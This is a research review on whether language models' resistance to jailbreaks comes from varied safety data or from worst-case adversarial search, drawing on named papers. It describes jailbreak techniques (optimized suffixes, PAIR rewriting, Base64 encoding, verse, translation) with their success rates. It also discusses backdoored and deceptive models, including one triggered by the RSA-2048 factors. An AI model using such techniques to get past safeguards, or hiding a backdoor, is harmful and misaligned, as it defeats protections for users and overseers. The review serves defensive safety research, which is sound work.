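# Does safety robustness in language models come from varied training data or from worst-case optimization?

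## What adversarial safety training does, and why its effect is hard to attribute

Adversarial safety training trains a language model to refuse harmful requests even when someone has disguised them. Developers start with a model that already declines most plainly worded harmful requests, generate inputs on which it fails, and train it to give the safe answer on those too. The method, now a standard defence for chat models, comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture.

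The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, lists adversarial training and data curation as separate areas of progress in making AI systems resist misuse. Their effects are much harder to separate within a training run. A developer who generates attacks against a model ends up with more kinds of harmful input than before, and those inputs are also the ones the model handles worst. If robustness then improves, either the added variety or the focus on worst cases could explain it. This matters in practice because searching for worst cases is expensive. If variety accounts for most of the improvement, developers could gather a wider range of prompts and skip the search.

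### How a chat model learns to refuse

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue a harmful passage about as readily as any other. It learns to refuse in later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of this training for OpenAI's reasoning models. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on safety-related prompts paired with good answers. A reasoning model writes those answers with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and another model filters out the unsafe ones. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, scoring models rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. For o3, a 2025 model, the rating depended on whether the model had been right to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied a safety score by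 a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is.

Either way, the model learns from a finite set of examples, and small changes in wording can expose the gaps between them. When Yuan and colleagues asked o3 the same technical question about fireworks in two versions, it refused the one that hinted at harm and answered the neutral one in full. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to exploit such gaps, so that a safety-trained model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are near-gibberish strings optimized by an algorithm, and others are simple changes to how the request is worded. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may withstand an optimized string and still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates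 it into a less common language. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimizes an average. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct output for it, and $D$ the distribution from which such pairs come. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$. Training then looks for the weights that solve

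$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, in practice the mean over a training set. This average can be very low while the model fails badly on inputs that lie close to the training examples but do not appear among them.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed what stands inside the expectation:

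$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, and the perturbation set $S$ contains the changes an attacker may make. For images, $S$ might allow every pixel to shift by a tiny amount. For each example, the inner maximization finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The label $y$ stays fixed because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat.

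Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from a random allowed point, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, returns to the nearest allowed point if the step has left $S$, and repeats. Training then updates the weights as usual, using the loss at the point where the search stopped. The "worst case" in adversarial training is therefore always the worst case that a particular search procedure found.

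Adversarial training has to be adapted for language models because a chat model can decline in countless acceptable ways, and the failure that matters is a harmful answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore search for the allowed change that makes a specific harmful answer most probable. They then update the weights to make that answer less probable and a refusal more probable. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state the goal more generally. Their inner step maximizes the expected rate of compliance over all the prompts an adversary could construct from a harmful request, for instance by adding a suffix or rephrasing it.

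The objective formally separates data from search, with $D$ supplying the examples and the maximum supplying the attack. This separation holds for small pixel changes. But when the adversary may rephrase prompts, the search itself produces new kinds of prompt. Much of what one would call variety in the data then comes from the maximum, which makes it hard to attribute robustness to data or search alone.

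### What the search may change

The most literal perturbation changes the text of the request, for example by appending a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{90}$ possible twenty-token suffixes, and because tokens are discrete, the search has to test many candidates. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, R2D2, an earlier method that trains on optimized suffixes, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to produce one adversarial example, while their own method needs 20.

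Attacks take less computation when they change a prompt's embeddings instead of its text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. An embedding-space perturbation adds a small vector to each embedding, usually with a cap on the vector's length. Embeddings vary continuously, so gradient steps work on them as they do on image pixels. However, the perturbed prompt may not correspond to anything a person could type.

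*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) leaves the input unchanged and perturbs the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It treats the model as an early part $f$ followed by a later part $g$, and replaces $g(f(x))$ with $g(f(x)+\delta)$. Some of the resulting activation patterns could not arise from any real input. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the search may then trigger failures that no known prompt triggers. If they are right, latent perturbations partly substitute for missing data, which again makes the effect of search hard to separate from the effect of varied data.

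In all these cases the search picks a change by its effect on the model's loss. In data augmentation, the developer instead adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped images or paraphrased prompts, and makes the alterations without looking at the model's errors. Xhonneux and colleagues use the term more loosely for fixed collections of prompts from attack generators, arguing that training on them does not adapt to the model as it changes. Such a collection may be out of date, but it is not augmentation in the strict sense, because its prompts come from a generator built to produce successful attacks.

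### Coverage, strength and refresh

The effect of adversarial training can be split into three ingredients: coverage, strength and refresh. Coverage is how much of the range of harmful inputs the model meets in use is represented in the training data. Gaps in coverage can be easy to overlook. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused requests phrased as commands, even harmless ones, but answered the same requests when they were phrased as polite questions. Strength is how hard each training input is for the current model. It depends on the size of the allowed change and the length of the search. Hu and colleagues put no limit on the size of their embedding perturbations and controlled strength through the number of search steps. Refresh is whether the developer recomputes the attacks as the model changes. R2D2 recomputes them only after a set number of training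 steps, to save computation.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten harmful requests, all English commands, and the model complies with them 2% of the time. More training on these ten would change little, so the developer runs a search that tries fifty disguises for each request and keeps the one most likely to make the model comply. Most of the ten disguised requests wrap the original in fiction, and the model complies with the ten 60% of the time. The developer trains the model on them until fiction stops working, then repeats the search. This time most of the disguised requests are translations, with a compliance rate of 50%, and the developer trains the model on those too. After both rounds, the success rate of a held-out attack, a kind not used in the training, has fallen from 80% to 30%.

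In that single run, coverage grew from one form of request to three. Strength also increased, because the new training prompts drew compliance at least half the time and the old ones almost never did. The translations were added only through refresh, when the developer searched again after the weights had changed. Any of these changes could be responsible for the 50-point improvement. Twenty disguises drawn at random from the same pool might have worked as well, and so might a second training pass over the first ten successful prompts.

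The ingredients are just as hard to separate in published methods. In every iteration, Akhondzadeh and colleagues build a new pool of five kinds of attack against the current model, keeping only prompts that a judge model scores as successful. They also change the training target, so that the model under attack learns to match, token by token, the predictions of a copy that has received the undisguised request. They acknowledge that causal claims about their method still need comparisons with matched variants.

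The effect of methods that start from the data is also hard to attribute. Hu and colleagues generate 1,000 new prompts for each harmful behaviour, try them all on the model they are about to train, and keep the sixteen most effective. The selected prompts are both more varied and harder than the original data.

Even an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution, can remove two ingredients at once. *CoDeL* (2026) defends AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read by training them against an adaptive attack search. Replacing that search with a fixed set of attacks raised the attack success rate from 4.2% to 9.7%. The fixed attacks aren't tailored to the current model and don't change as it learns, so both strength and refresh drop. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), also a training method for agents, includes a finer comparison between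 two versions. An attacking model writes new tasks throughout training in both, but it keeps learning in only one. That version did better on every reported measure, so new attacks from an unchanging attacker are apparently a weaker form of refresh.

### The attacks that serve as tests

Four attacks recur in experiments on language models, and they probe rather different weaknesses.

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) optimizes a suffix of tokens, often unreadable, using the target model's gradients.
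- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in light of the target's replies.
- Best-of-N tries many random variants of a prompt until one succeeds.
- Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to sample prompts that would plausibly precede a given harmful answer.

### What a controlled comparison would need

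Yuan and colleagues ran a clean comparison of two versions of a reasoning model. Both versions had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind of safety training. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5, but acknowledged that these models differ in many other respects. Product announcements tend to rely on this looser kind of comparison. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits new robustness training with making the model significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no particular reason to doubt the improvement, but the overview does not separate the contributions of different causes.

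For adversarial training, the comparison takes several runs from the same starting model with the same number of weight updates.

| Training run | Harmful prompts | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| No-attack control | Original set | None |
| Random-noise control | Original set | Random, equal in size to the searched one |
| Varied-data arm | Wider set | None |
| Frozen-attack arm | Original set | Searched once, against the starting model |
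| Full adversarial training | Original set | Searched again as the model changes |
| Combined arm | Wider set | Searched again as the model changes |

Xhonneux and colleagues ran a no-attack control, which turns off the inner maximization and keeps the rest of the training run the same. Any robustness that remains comes from fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals. A large gap in robustness between this control and the full run is good evidence that the perturbations matter. It doesn't show that the benefit comes from worst-case optimization, because the control removes all perturbations along with the search for the worst one. Training on slightly perturbed inputs might help whatever the direction of the perturbation.

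This is why Casper and colleagues included random noise of equal size as a control in their latent-space experiments. If noise works as well as searched perturbations, the model needed only some exposure to the neighbourhood of its training examples, which is a local kind of coverage. If searched perturbations work better, their direction matters. Perturbations of equal size can still differ in difficulty, because a random step among thousands of dimensions will usually raise the loss far less than a searched one. The control is meant to expose this difference.

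The varied-data arm is the hardest to build properly. To isolate the effect of coverage, a developer has to choose the additional prompts without looking at the model's errors, or match them in difficulty to prompts from the original range. Hu and colleagues come close with a run that trains on their diffusion-generated prompts without search, but those prompts have already passed the filter for effectiveness.

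The combined arm shows whether the gains from data and from search add up or overlap, which bears on Hu and colleagues' view that the two reduce separate sources of error. All six runs also need to refuse harmless requests at about the same rate, since a model that refuses everything will withstand any attack.

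## The case that worst-case search does the work

Supporters of worst-case search argue that the most serious failures are too rare, and occur on inputs too odd, for developers to find them by collecting more examples. They conclude that developers have to search for these failures during training and keep searching as the model changes. Researchers worried about catastrophes and researchers in robust optimization reached this view in different ways.

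### Failures too rare to sample

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) addresses settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, using the writing of text in which no one is injured as a testbed. Average performance is a poor target in such settings because a model that gives one disastrous answer in ten million still has an excellent average. Its training data also probably contains no example of the failure.

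A simple model in Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) makes the problem concrete. Suppose an AI system behaves acceptably on all $N$ steps of its training and then faces $M$ steps in use, drawn from the same distribution. Let $p$ be its unknown chance of behaving acceptably on any one step, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After $N$ clean steps the probability density of $p$ is $(N+1)p^N$. Averaging $p^M$ over that density gives the chance of no failure in use, and the chance of at least one failure is what remains:

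$$1-\frac{N+1}{N+M+1}=\frac{M}{N+M+1}.$$

After a million clean training examples, a model has a 99% chance of failing at least once in the next hundred million conversations. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need about 99 clean examples for every later conversation. The calculation's starting assumption is pessimistic for a model with a good record, but under most other assumptions too, $N$ clean samples can only rule out failures more common than roughly one in $N$. The calculation also assumes that use resembles training, while people who write jailbreaks deliberately try to make it differ.

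Hubinger builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to train an adversary to find inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably and penalize the model for them. Christiano's goal is high performance on average and acceptable behaviour on every input. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing useful. This demand is more reasonable than it may sound, because a chat model can always refuse, so it doesn't have to be competent on every strange prompt to be safe on all of them.

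Mądry and colleagues reach a similar position from robust optimization, which they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. They wanted a defence against a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody had yet devised, and their min-max objective provides one in principle. If the largest loss over the perturbation set is small for a given input, no allowed change to that input can cause a large loss, so no allowed attack can succeed. A collection of examples, however varied, gives no such guarantee for inputs it leaves out.

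### A linear example

A simple classifier shows why search might find what sampling misses. It multiplies each of 10,000 input numbers by a weight of 0.01, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.01^2}=1$. An attacker may raise or lower each input number by $e$.

If coin tosses decide the directions, each number changes the score by $+0.01e$ or $-0.01e$. These contributions mostly cancel. Their mean is zero and their variances add up to $10{,}000\times(0.01e)^2=e^2$, so the score typically shifts by about $e$. If the attacker instead moves every number in the direction that lowers the score, nothing cancels and the score falls by $10{,}000\times 0.01e=100e$. The two perturbations differ only in their signs, so each number changes by the same amount and the whole vector has the same length in both cases.

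Suppose an input has a score of $20e$, well on the "yes" side. Random noise would have to shift the score by twenty times its typical amount to change the answer. The worst-case perturbation changes the answer easily, and would bring the score to zero even if the attacker could move each number by only $0.2e$.

More sampling hardly helps. The best of a thousand random draws lowers the score by about $3e$, the best of a million by about $5e$, and the best of a billion by about $6e$. Even a shift of $10e$, a tenth of the maximum, turns up about once in $10^{23}$ draws. There are roughly $10^{3010}$ possible patterns of signs, and exactly one of them is the worst. Yet a single gradient computation finds it, because the derivative of the score with respect to each input number is that number's weight, and the sign of the weight shows which way to move. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an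 early attack on image classifiers, applies the same rule to neural networks:

$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed change per coordinate. In a linear classifier this one step gives the exact worst case. In a neural network it gives an approximation, which is why Mądry and colleagues take many smaller steps.

The two kinds of perturbation also affect training differently. For an input on the "yes" side with score $m$, training on noise uses scores scattered around $m$, with a spread of $e\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. Worst-case training uses the score $m-e\sum|w_i|$. With $m=20e$, the worst-case version produces a confident error every time, while the noisy version almost never produces an error and so changes the classifier little.

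The gain from search depends on the classifier. A classifier that put all its weight on one input number would shift by $e$ in both cases. The hundredfold gap appears because the classifier in this example weights 10,000 numbers equally, and 100 is the square root of 10,000. A prompt's embeddings also contain thousands of numbers, so the argument probably carries over to embedding-space perturbations. It is probably weaker for rewording, since Best-of-N succeeds with random variants. That attack would almost never succeed if working variants were as rare as working sign patterns. When one variant in fifty works, a hundred random tries find at least one about 87% of the time.

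### Training at the worst point

Finding the worst case is only half the job. The developer also has to change the weights so that the worst case improves, and the worst case moves whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, deals with this difficulty. Write the worst-case loss for one example as

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

If a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, and the loss is smooth enough, then

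$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

The developer finds the worst allowed change, $\delta^*$, holds it fixed, and computes the ordinary training gradient there. The result is the gradient of the worst-case loss. Although $\delta^*$ shifts slightly when the weights change, it already maximizes the loss, so the shift has no first-order effect. Training on random perturbations, or on a fixed list of attacks, follows the gradient of a different objective.

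Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their loss has kinks, and projected gradient descent finds local maxima that may not be global. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and answer them largely with experiments. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The loss on attacked examples also fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but they allow that isolated points with much higher loss may exist.

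The guarantee is weaker when the search only approximates the maximum. The loss at the attack it finds can be lower than the true maximum, so a low training loss no longer shows that every allowed attack fails. The gradient is also computed at that attack, which may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues argue that the gradient still makes progress against the attack found, because the theorem applies to a smaller perturbation set in which that attack is the worst. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading when the search falls well short of the maximum.

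Even a perfect search for the worst attack may not be enough. Suppose two attacks on the same input tie for worst, each with a loss of 2.0. An update computed from the first might lower its loss to 1.9 but raise the second's to 2.1, so the worst-case loss rises. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a similar counterexample to a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. In it, following the gradient computed at an optimal attack increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to using only one adversarial example per input.

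The proposed repair computes each update from several attacks on the same input, which brings some variety back into the maximization. On a standard dataset of small photographs, Latorre and colleagues found that it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary projected gradient descent still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, both very common components, and they say current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem is a good reason to try training at the worst point, but it doesn't establish that this is why such training works.

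Danskin's reasoning fits chat models even less closely. Xhonneux and colleagues search for a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, then update the model to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. Danskin's reasoning applies only to the first part of the update, because the perturbation that most favours the harmful answer need not be the one that most suppresses the refusal. They considered a separate search for each part but left it to future work, noting the extra computation. They also found that a one-step search gave robustness comparable to their usual ten steps, though it reduced the model's usefulness slightly more. An approximate maximum may therefore be good enough, at least for small perturbations of embeddings.

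### Why fixed attacks go out of date

Xhonneux and colleagues object that fixed attack datasets do not adapt to the model. An attack is specific to a particular set of weights, and training changes those weights. The researchers call training on such datasets "orthogonal" to their own method, so the two could be combined.

The linear classifier shows how this can happen. A developer computes the worst perturbation for the original weights, stores it, and trains on it. Suppose training keeps every weight the same size but flips the sign of half of them. The stored attack now lowers the score by $50e$ through the 5,000 unchanged weights and raises it by $50e$ through the others, so its net effect is zero and the classifier seems immune. A fresh search would still find a perturbation that shifts the score by $100e$. Resisting the stored attack puts only one condition on the 10,000 weights, so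 the classifier can still be vulnerable in every other direction. Whether training produces such weights depends on the data, but the stored attack does nothing to prevent it.

Mądry and colleagues measured something close to this in an image classifier after adversarial training. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 86.0% of images carrying attacks computed against an ordinarily trained version of the same network. Attacks computed against the adversarially trained network itself, by the same seven-step search, cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The researchers also reject training on attacks computed against similar networks, because a fresh search reliably breaks the resulting model.

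Recomputing the attacks throughout training is not enough either. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same network this way on one-step FGSM attacks, it reached 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against the multi-step search. Supporters of worst-case optimization can fairly say that the weaker search never found the worst case. But Mądry and colleagues explain the failure by saying that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network overfits, and this explanation concerns the variety of the attacks as much as their strength. They add that one-step attacks work reasonably well when the allowed change is small, because the loss is then close to linear. This may be why a single step was enough for Xhonneux and colleagues.

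### What the guarantee leaves out

Even an exact solution to the min-max problem protects only against changes in the perturbation set. A set of small pixel changes describes one real threat fairly well. For chat models, nobody has written down a set that contains every way of disguising a harmful request, and the sets researchers search are much narrower.

Xhonneux and colleagues limit the shift in each token's embedding to 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model, and their search cannot add or remove tokens. A request that has been reworded, translated or wrapped in a story usually has a different number of tokens in a different order, so it lies outside what this search covers. R2D2 can add a suffix but never rewrites the request. This could explain why its model answered politely phrased requests that it refused when they were phrased as commands. Xhonneux and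 colleagues noticed the same pattern in their own models, for both harmful and harmless requests.

Training a model to resist one set of attacks can weaken its protection against others. Casper and colleagues found that training an image classifier against small pixel changes left most saved versions of it more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

The evidence on language models supports worst-case search more than the theory alone would suggest. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on embedding perturbations would protect against attacks written in text, and it often did. On one model, PAIR's rewritten requests succeeded 10% of the time after this training and 40% of the time after R2D2, though those rates come from only forty test requests. Fine-tuning a smaller model without the perturbations did not make it more robust. On two other models, however, PAIR still had a high success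 rate after training with perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues say that their method depends on the breadth of the harmful dataset and might improve with a larger one. Rewritten prompts were never in the perturbation set, so the min-max guarantee cannot explain why the training generalized to them.

### Searching for failures with no known input

Searching over inputs cannot find every failure. Hubinger gives the example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. An adversary cannot produce that input during training, because that would mean factoring the number, but the model can easily recognize the factors if someone publishes them later. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also treats deceptive models as a case where adversarial training might fail, and looks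 for ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes it.

Christiano's answer was to let the adversary describe a situation in which the model misbehaves, such as "an input that contains the factors", without having to construct one. He called such descriptions pseudo-inputs and set two conditions on them. The adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if any exists, and it must still be feasible for the model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second condition excludes descriptions like "whatever would make the model want to cause harm", which no model could pass.

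Latent-space perturbations put a similar idea into practice, and Casper and colleagues credit Christiano and Hubinger among its sources. A trigger can only cause harm by changing the model's activations, so a search that changes them directly may not need to find the trigger. The limit on perturbation size serves the same purpose as Christiano's second condition, since an unlimited change could force almost any output.

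Backdoors offer a direct test. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted through poisoned training data, that switches on harmful behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five language models without knowing the triggers. They compared four versions of training. The first was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The second added a search for latent perturbations that made the harmful answer more likely. The third instead added a red team's guesses at the triggers to the training prompts, and the fourth combined the guesses with the search.

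A separate scoring model then rated the answers given when the real trigger was present, with higher scores for safer answers. One of the five models scored −12.9 at the start. Preference training raised its score to −8.7, and adding the guessed triggers raised it to −4.2. Latent search without the guesses raised it to 2.7, slightly above the original model's score with no trigger. Latent search with the guesses raised it to 3.8. Latent search greatly weakened the backdoor in all five models, whereas preference training alone barely weakened most of the backdoors and made one slightly stronger.

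This is good evidence that search can find failures that the available data doesn't cover, though better data still helped once the search was in place. Sheshadri and colleagues had to know roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like. Their comparison also had no random-noise control, so some of the benefit may have come from perturbing the activations at all, rather than from the search. All their models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

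Casper and colleagues had less consistent results with an untargeted search, which pushes the model away from good answers without aiming at a particular bad one. They planted the same backdoors in two copies of a language model and fine-tuned each copy on a different dataset. Latent perturbations removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on the other. In some configurations, training with either kind of perturbation, or with random noise, entrenched the backdoor.

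## The case that coverage of harmful inputs does the work

Adversarial training searches for worst cases around the harmful requests a developer has already collected. Supporters of coverage argue that the most important failures involve kinds of request missing from that collection. On this view, a model complies with a disguised request because its safety training contained nothing like it. If so, searching harder around the existing examples will achieve little, and the developer needs broader data.

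### Mismatched generalization

The usual version of this argument comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Safety training uses much less data than pretraining, and the data is less varied, so a language model has many abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model can interpret the request, but its refusal training doesn't generalize to it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization.

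Their main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. Large models learn to read it from their general training text, while safety data probably contained no encoded requests. The researchers took 32 harmful requests from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used on their own models. When the requests were written in ordinary English, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude v1.3 with none. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, the rates rose to 34% and 38%. When only the request was encoded, the rates were 9% and 0%, so the unfamiliar form of the answer mattered too.

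GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with 3% of the encoded requests, because it usually couldn't read them. This fits the hypothesis well, since the weakness appeared only in models that could. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models will keep acquiring new weaknesses of this kind unless safety training expands along with their abilities.

Wei and colleagues describe a second cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. Wei and colleagues trace this problem to the training objective, so broader data would not fully solve it. Their evidence for both causes is indirect because they had no access to the companies' training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent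 hypothesis and says that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail.

### Failures that are easy to sample

A later study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse, with the same instruction each time. Across 25 models, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.1% for the original requests to 43.1% for the verse. The researchers did not tailor the poems to each model or keep only the ones that worked.

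Random sampling would find these failures far more easily than the worst case of a linear classifier, which it would almost never find. If a model complies with 43% of such poems, a random sample of ten would include at least one success more than 99% of the time. A developer who thought to test verse could find the problem in minutes without any optimization. The same may be true of requests in the past tense.

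The effect varied greatly between companies. Verse raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Safety training can evidently extend to verse, at least in models from 2025. Bisconti and colleagues leave open whether the more resistant models had seen more varied data. They also found that smaller models often resisted better than larger ones from the same company. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 6.1% of the poems and GPT-5 nano to 1.5%. One explanation they suggest is that small models fail to understand the metaphors, which would match the Base64 result. A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), attributes the effect of verse mainly to mismatched generalization but says competing objectives probably contribute too.

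Publicly available safety datasets have large gaps. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined six of them and found most prompts concentrated in a few areas, such as violent crime and sexual content. Of the ten jailbreak tactics the paper lists, five each appeared in 4% or fewer of the prompts in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. The data companies use for their own chat models are mostly private and may be much broader.

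### An expensive search on narrow data

R2D2 combines a strong search with narrow data. *HarmBench* (2024) describes how the method keeps a pool of 180 harmful prompts and uses GCG to re-optimize their suffixes as the model changes. It resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to make the suffixes more varied. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that full training takes about 166 million passes through the model, at least 299 times as many as their own methods need.

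Training against GCG protected the R2D2 model well from GCG, but much less from attacks that rewrite the request. *HarmBench* compares R2D2 with Zephyr, a similar chat model without adversarial training. GCG succeeded 90.5% of the time on Zephyr and 0% on R2D2, and undisguised harmful requests succeeded 83% of the time on Zephyr and 1% on R2D2. PAIR, a rewriting attack, succeeded 70% of the time on Zephyr and 57.5% on R2D2. TAP, a related method that explores many rewrites, succeeded 83% of the time on Zephyr and 76.5% on R2D2. *HarmBench* concludes that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks.

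R2D2 did protect against some attacks that its training never included. The success rate of jailbreaks written by people fell from 83.4% to 5.2%. These jailbreaks usually put a request inside a fixed template without rewording it, which may be why R2D2 protected against them much more than against PAIR and TAP.

Ordinary benchmarks had also missed the R2D2 model's sensitivity to phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute it to the training data, in which most harmful requests were commands with openings such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model refused even "Tell me a story", but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The researchers measured the problem with harmless commands, multiple-choice exam questions and politely worded harmful requests, and ran the same tests on a version of Zephyr that they had trained with embedding perturbations.

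| Test | Zephyr | R2D2 | Zephyr after embedding-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless commands answered, out of 40 | 100% | 42.5% | 99% |
| Exam questions refused, out of 5,700 | 0 | 308 | 217 |
| Attack success rate of polite harmful requests | 52.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

A model trained on harmful commands can reduce its loss by learning to refuse commands in general. R2D2's search changes only the suffix, so it doesn't discourage this shortcut. Adding polite harmful requests and harmless commands to the training data would discourage it, and a developer can write both without a search. R2D2's training also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, but they evidently didn't prevent the model from learning the shortcut.

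The polite requests succeeded against the R2D2 model 12.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the undisguised requests in *HarmBench*. This is a smaller weakness than the story example suggests, and R2D2 still resisted the polite requests far better than Zephyr did. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, since Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the automatic classifier sometimes marked unsafe answers as safe.

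The last column of the table is a problem for the coverage argument. Xhonneux and colleagues took their harmful requests from the same dataset, yet their model answered nearly all the harmless commands and none of the polite harmful requests. Narrow data therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of search either, because R2D2 started from a model without chat training and their model started from a finished chat model. Both adversarially trained models also refused hundreds of exam questions, few of which are commands, so some of the over-refusal must have another cause.

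PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is also uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues report 40% in their text but 60% in their full results. *HarmBench* reports 57.5% from a larger test, which supports the higher figure.

### How quickly random examples cover the range

A simple calculation illustrates why broader data can help so much. Imagine that people disguise harmful requests in 50 equally common ways, such as verse, translation or fiction. Call each way a family. A random training example has a 98% chance of missing any given family, so the chance that 100 independent examples all miss it is

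$$0.98^{100}\approx 0.13.$$

On average, about 13% of the harmful requests a deployed model receives come from families missing from the training data. With 200 examples, this share falls to $0.98^{200}$, or about 2%.

Assume also that the model refuses every request from a family it has seen and complies with all others. Doubling the data then cuts the average attack success rate from 13% to 2%. If the developer instead keeps the first 100 examples and searches for the worst suffix to add to each, the rate stays at 13% no matter how long the search runs.

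Real families are not equally common. If only one harmful request in 10,000 uses a particular disguise, 200 random examples will miss it 98% of the time, and it takes about 46,000 to have a 99% chance of including it. A developer who knows about the disguise can write an example of it. With a complete list of the 50 families, 50 examples would be enough, but that list is hard to make.

### An attacker can choose the family

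The main objection to relying on coverage is that attackers don't pick their disguises at random. In the same illustration, 200 examples leave out an average of 0.9 families, and the chance that at least one is missing is about 60%. An attacker who tries all 50 families will find any missing one and can then use it for every request. The same training data give a 2% failure rate against random requests and a 60% chance of complete failure against a persistent attacker. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 420 examples, even if every family were equally common.

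Wei and colleagues saw this difference in real models. Of the 28 attacks they tried on Claude v1.3, 12 never worked, but at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. Role-play attacks almost always failed, with the most successful one reaching a 9% success rate, but this training didn't stop the other attacks.

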